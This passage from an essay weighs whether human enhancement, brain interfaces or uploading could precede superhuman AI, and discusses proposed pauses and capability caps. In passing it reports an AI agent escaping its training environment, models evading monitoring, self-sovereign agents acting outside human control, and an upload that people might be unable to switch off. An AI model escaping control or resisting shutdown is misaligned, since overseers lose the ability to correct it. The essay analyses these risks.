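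Vinge had hoped to show that amplification was safer than pure AI, but he ended up unsure. He feared that enhanced individuals would form "a rather sinister elite", because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and a mind built from scratch might be gentler. He also thought that no ban on AI could hold, because every advance in automation is so advantageous that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. If he was right about bans, amplification could come before superhuman AI only if it were developed faster.

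Vinge's predicted dates for superhuman intelligence have held up better than his predicted route to it. Engineers trained neural networks on an enormous amount of human writing without first having to work out what a person is, and this proved much easier than connecting anything comparable to a brain.

### Bostrom's two transitions

By 2014, when he published *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superhuman minds first. Surgery is dangerous, and a healthy person can get most of the benefits of an implant from a screen and a keyboard. Each brain also stores ideas in its own way, so an implant couldn't simply load them into a brain.

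Bostrom took uploading more seriously but worried that research toward it could produce brain-like AI first. Scientists partway to copying a brain would have learned a good deal about how the cortex works, and they could use that partial knowledge to build such an AI before they could copy any particular person faithfully. He thought an AI assembled from half-understood pieces might be more dangerous than either an upload or an AI designed on clear principles.

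Even if faithful uploads did come first, somebody could still build pure AI later, so humanity would have to get through two dangerous transitions. If *E* is the chance that the arrival of uploads ends in catastrophe, and *A* is the chance that the later arrival of pure AI does, the combined risk is

1 − (1 − *E*)(1 − *A*).

Uploads might reduce *A*. They would have human motives, could think faster than biological people, and would have more time to work on making AI safe. The table uses invented figures to show when this is enough. It assumes that *E* is 15 per cent and that the uploads' help reduces the risk from pure AI by a third. The last row adds an even chance that research on uploading produces brain-like AI first, with a risk ten percentage points higher than that of ordinary AI.

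| | Moderate view of AI risk | Pessimistic view |
|---|---|---|
| Pure AI comes first | 30% | 80% |
| Pure AI comes after uploads (*A*) | 20% | 53% |
| Uploads first, both transitions combined | 32% | 60% |
| Attempt at uploads, with an even chance of brain-like AI instead | 36% | 75% |

On the moderate view, putting uploads first slightly increases the total risk. It would reduce the total risk only if the uploads brought *A* below about 18 per cent. On the pessimistic view, putting uploads first is clearly safer, even allowing for brain-like AI. Bostrom, without using numbers, similarly concluded that the upload-first path should attract only someone quite pessimistic about biological people's ability to handle AI.

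The argument assumes that pure AI arrives eventually. If uploads could enforce a permanent ban on it, perhaps with inspection teams like Shulman's, *A* would be zero and the combined risk would be 15 per cent in both columns. The result also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Someone who believes that uploading kills the patient would put *E* far above 15 per cent if most of humanity uploaded.

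### The order in late 2026

Pure AI is now far ahead of merging. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, reported on 9 September that OpenAI's agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. He added that AI was not yet improving itself from one generation to the next without people (recursive self-improvement). In November OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of their training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the scores barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then improved enormously by GPT-6.2.

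Brain implants are still in trials with paralysed patients, and children born from embryos selected today won't grow up until the 2040s. The median neuroscientist in Zeleznikow-Johnston's survey gave human uploads a 50% chance of arriving by about 2125. For merging to come before superhuman AI, AI progress would have to stop for decades, or research on merging would have to go many times faster.

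AI has also advanced this far without much help from brain scans, so Bostrom's fear of brain-like AI matters less than it did. That fear still matters somewhat, because discoveries about how the brain represents knowledge could improve AI long before they let anyone load knowledge into a brain.

### Halting AI while people get smarter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. They don't think merging could save anyone by letting people keep up with AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, compares enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to race the Model T. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a horse as fast as a car is possible in principle,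 but nobody was going to build one before the car. They add that if a person could control ten computers by thought, an AI could control a million.

If Anyone Builds It's *Why would making humans smarter help?* does support enhancing people, but for a different purpose. It proposes raising some researchers a step or two above Einstein or John von Neumann so that they can solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI reliably want what its builders intend. It compares today's researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell real knowledge of how to make gold from the illusion of it. People with better judgement might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't.

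Yudkowsky and Soares expect the enhanced researchers to need years or decades, and they want AI companies shut down first. If parents chose embryos in 2027, the children would be born in 2028 and could begin research at twenty-five, in 2053. Ten years of research would take them to 2063, so the shutdown would have to last about 36 years. A method that worked on adults would save most of that time, but no such method exists.

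The halt would also have to be worldwide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to delay superintelligence for "potentially decades". Limiting computer chips would not be enough, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), because progress would continue through better data and algorithms. Inspectors might therefore have to police research too. Policing research is harder than counting chips because an idea for an algorithm can fit on a sheet of paper, though testing it usually takes a lot of computing power.

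tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, offers a quick argument that smarter people would make extinction less likely. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so making them more intelligent probably would. The first step is doubtful, because a duller humanity might never have invented nuclear weapons or AI. The argument works better during a halt, when the extra intelligence couldn't go into building AI faster.

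If the plan succeeded, people might later become artilects with the help of an AI they could trust. But the enhanced researchers would still be biological humans, and they would first have to make that AI safe.

### Defensive technology and consumer devices

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, included merging in a broader programme in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argued for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. He worried that even a kind superintelligence would leave people as its pets, and merging seemed to him the most natural route to a superintelligent future that people still had real control over. Brain interfaces would come first, and uploading might follow. The interfaces would cut the time a person and an AI take to exchange ideas from seconds to milliseconds,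 so people would have less reason to hand over whole decisions.

Buterin set no date for any of this, but in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he suggested a way to gain time in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new authorisation every week, which could cover either all the chips or none. The bodies could then cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Chip makers and the major powers would have to install this system before they needed it. The pause could be very valuable for preparing defences against an attack, but it would do little for merging, since babies conceived at its start would be at most about 15 months old when it ended.

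Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, opposed any pause in AI development. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, he argued that hard limits on AI would commit governments to using violence anywhere in the world to police software, which costs nothing to copy. He expected people to accept the risks of AI instead, and thought they would need to merge with machines much faster to keep control of events. He mainly meant devices that need no surgery, such as earphones that read the brain's electrical activity. With enough brain data, an AI might write the essay someone had in mind before they could put it into words.

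Ball's proposal needs the least time and enforcement. Companies already sell early versions of these devices, and he mainly asks governments to pass privacy laws covering brain data and to show restraint in regulating everything else. He also hopes people will be able to opt out, but he doubts markets alone would make that possible.

Ball describes a much weaker kind of merging than de Garis's Cyborgs had in mind, because the user would still think at the speed of neurons. He admits that nobody knows whether it would let people keep pace. It might even help pure AI. Ball suggests that AI could use these devices to learn tacit knowledge, the skills people have but can't explain. A company could also use recordings from the devices to train an AI that needed no human partner.

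Ball has since become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he has written about the possibility of "self-sovereign" AI agents that earn money and buy their own computing power outside human control.

### Limits tied to human ability

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for deliberate limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future, and they warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

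*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Enhancing people could therefore allow more capable AI, and people wouldn't need to catch up with an AI that was racing ahead, because the limits would hold it back.

But the proposal needs a definition of human ability. If a person's score includes the help of an AI, each better model would raise the limit for the next one, leaving no effective limit. Testing people without AI would prevent this, but it would also exclude hybrids, whose artificial parts are supposed to belong to them. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, so he has a personal interest in how human ability is defined.

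OpenAI suggests perplexity as the yardstick, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) recommends it as a common measure for AI developers. As a model reads a text, it gives a probability, *p*, to each piece that actually comes next. Its perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among ten equally likely options.

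Before passing the first threshold, developers would have to show that they could still monitor their models. Altman and Brockman don't say where that threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Their proposal therefore doesn't guarantee any particular amount of time for merging, and it depends on rival companies cooperating.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared limits and published Anthropic's own figures, but objected to relying on pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that three OpenAI models with almost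 identical losses, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137, so a cap on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

A company could also make its loss look worse without weakening its model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable.

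Kaplan still worries that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of models pursuing the wrong aims. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, with independent auditors working inside the companies.

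Better measures would make a cap harder to evade, but Larsen and colleagues warn that companies could still discover better algorithms without using them. If the cap collapsed after five years, companies could apply five years of discoveries almost at once, leaving people who had counted on a gradual race very little time to merge. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, preferably alongside limits on algorithmic research, because even a temporary delay can be useful.

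### How long a pause could last

A pause in AI development might not last nearly as long as merging needs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rival countries to stop advancing AI. Either could cheat in secret, and the other would need time to find out and respond. As computers improved, a cheater would need less time to reach the capability level at which AI was frozen, leaving the other country less time to respond. In the paper's worked example, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months. Verified safety research done equally by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8.

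The 36 years needed to raise and train a generation of enhanced researchers is almost fourteen times the longest of these periods. Gan's figures come from a single example. The response time shrinks because computing power keeps growing, so a treaty that also stopped the production of advanced chips might last longer, though it would require far more of the countries that signed it.

Companies' pauses so far have been even shorter. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its training environment, and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his company's six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*), but thirty-six years is more than 300 times as long.

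AI might shorten the wait by doing much of the research. A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* wrote that in a well-coordinated world, the best path would be to have a weak superintelligence help develop brain emulation. If AI sped this work up tenfold, the 99 years until the neuroscientists' median date would shrink to about ten. But AI would have to speed up every step, including making microscopes and experimenting on living animals. Ten years is also still nearly four times as long as Gan's longest agreement.

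This plan also needs an AI that can transform neuroscience but can't escape control, and a developer willing to stop there. The commenter doubted that a developer would stop. Altman and Brockman's limits are meant to hold AI at roughly that level, though so far they have no way to keep it there.

### Whom to upload first

Even if a pause lasted long enough for people to be enhanced or uploaded, those people could themselves be a danger. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) argue in *Uploading Brain into Computer* that a working upload would inevitably become superintelligent and would begin with all the memories, values and flaws of the person it copied. They compare choosing whom to upload to deciding "what sort of god we would like to have".

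Rather than hold a popular election, they would select a volunteer between 21 and 65 who has been happy for a long time, avoids conflict, cares more about other people's welfare than about power, and is a competent researcher. Project staff and their families could not apply, because they might feel pressured to volunteer. Candidates would train for a long time, as the early American astronauts did, which would let the selectors get to know them. It would also give candidates time to withdraw, which they would need because an upload might be unable to get anyone to switch it off.

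Feygin and colleagues may be wrong that superintelligence is inevitable, since Hanson's emulations stay recognisably human for as long as nobody knows how to improve a brain. Their criteria for choosing candidates are sensible but hard to apply. A power-hungry candidate would have a strong reason to fake answers on a personality test, and Laakasuo found that manipulative people were more likely to approve of uploading. Even an honest candidate has behaved well only as an ordinary person among equals who could object, which is weak evidence of how they would behave if they could think a thousand times faster and copy themselves.

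Uploading several unrelated people at the same time would probably be safer, so that each had equals. Copies of one carefully chosen person would be a poor substitute, because they would all have the same weaknesses. The hosts could also run the uploads at normal human speed for the first few years, on computers cut off from the internet.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a power grab by enhanced people is a reasonable worry. They think it is manageable if the people are visibly altruistic to begin with, become more intelligent only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution. They are reassured partly because these people would have ordinary human brains and emotions, and would not have to stay sane while growing into minds millions of times larger. Merging would require people to stay sane through that growth, so this defence of enhancement doesn't extend to becoming an artilect.

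### Merging by permission

If superhuman AI comes first, people may still be able to merge with machines, perhaps within years, because the AI could do the necessary neuroscience. But they would need the consent of the AI or of whoever controlled it. An AI that was trying to kill people would not upload them. A company or government that controlled the AI could restrict merging to people it favoured.

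*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at a large company, who said he could see no future for humanity except permanent rule by an AI, and hoped it would be benevolent. Such an AI might be happy to give people long lives as uploads, but it would have more reason to hesitate before giving them abilities equal to its own, for the same reason that Feygin and colleagues worry about the first upload. Long lives without equal abilities would satisfy people who want to escape death, but not those who want to become gods or keep humanity in charge.

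The patients would also have to trust the AI's claim that the procedure worked. If they sealed answers to questions about their childhood beforehand, the answers might expose a poor copy made by human engineers. But a superintelligence that had scanned the brain might infer the answers and build an imitation that gave them correctly.

A late merger would have one real advantage, which is that nobody would have to hurry if a trustworthy AI were keeping the peace. People could choose gradual replacement over a destructive scan, spend decades watching how the first volunteers fared, and turn down any upgrade that threatened what they cared about. They would have a better chance of remaining themselves than people who merged to win a race. But they would first have to survive the arrival of an AI they could not resist, a risk Terrans refuse to take.
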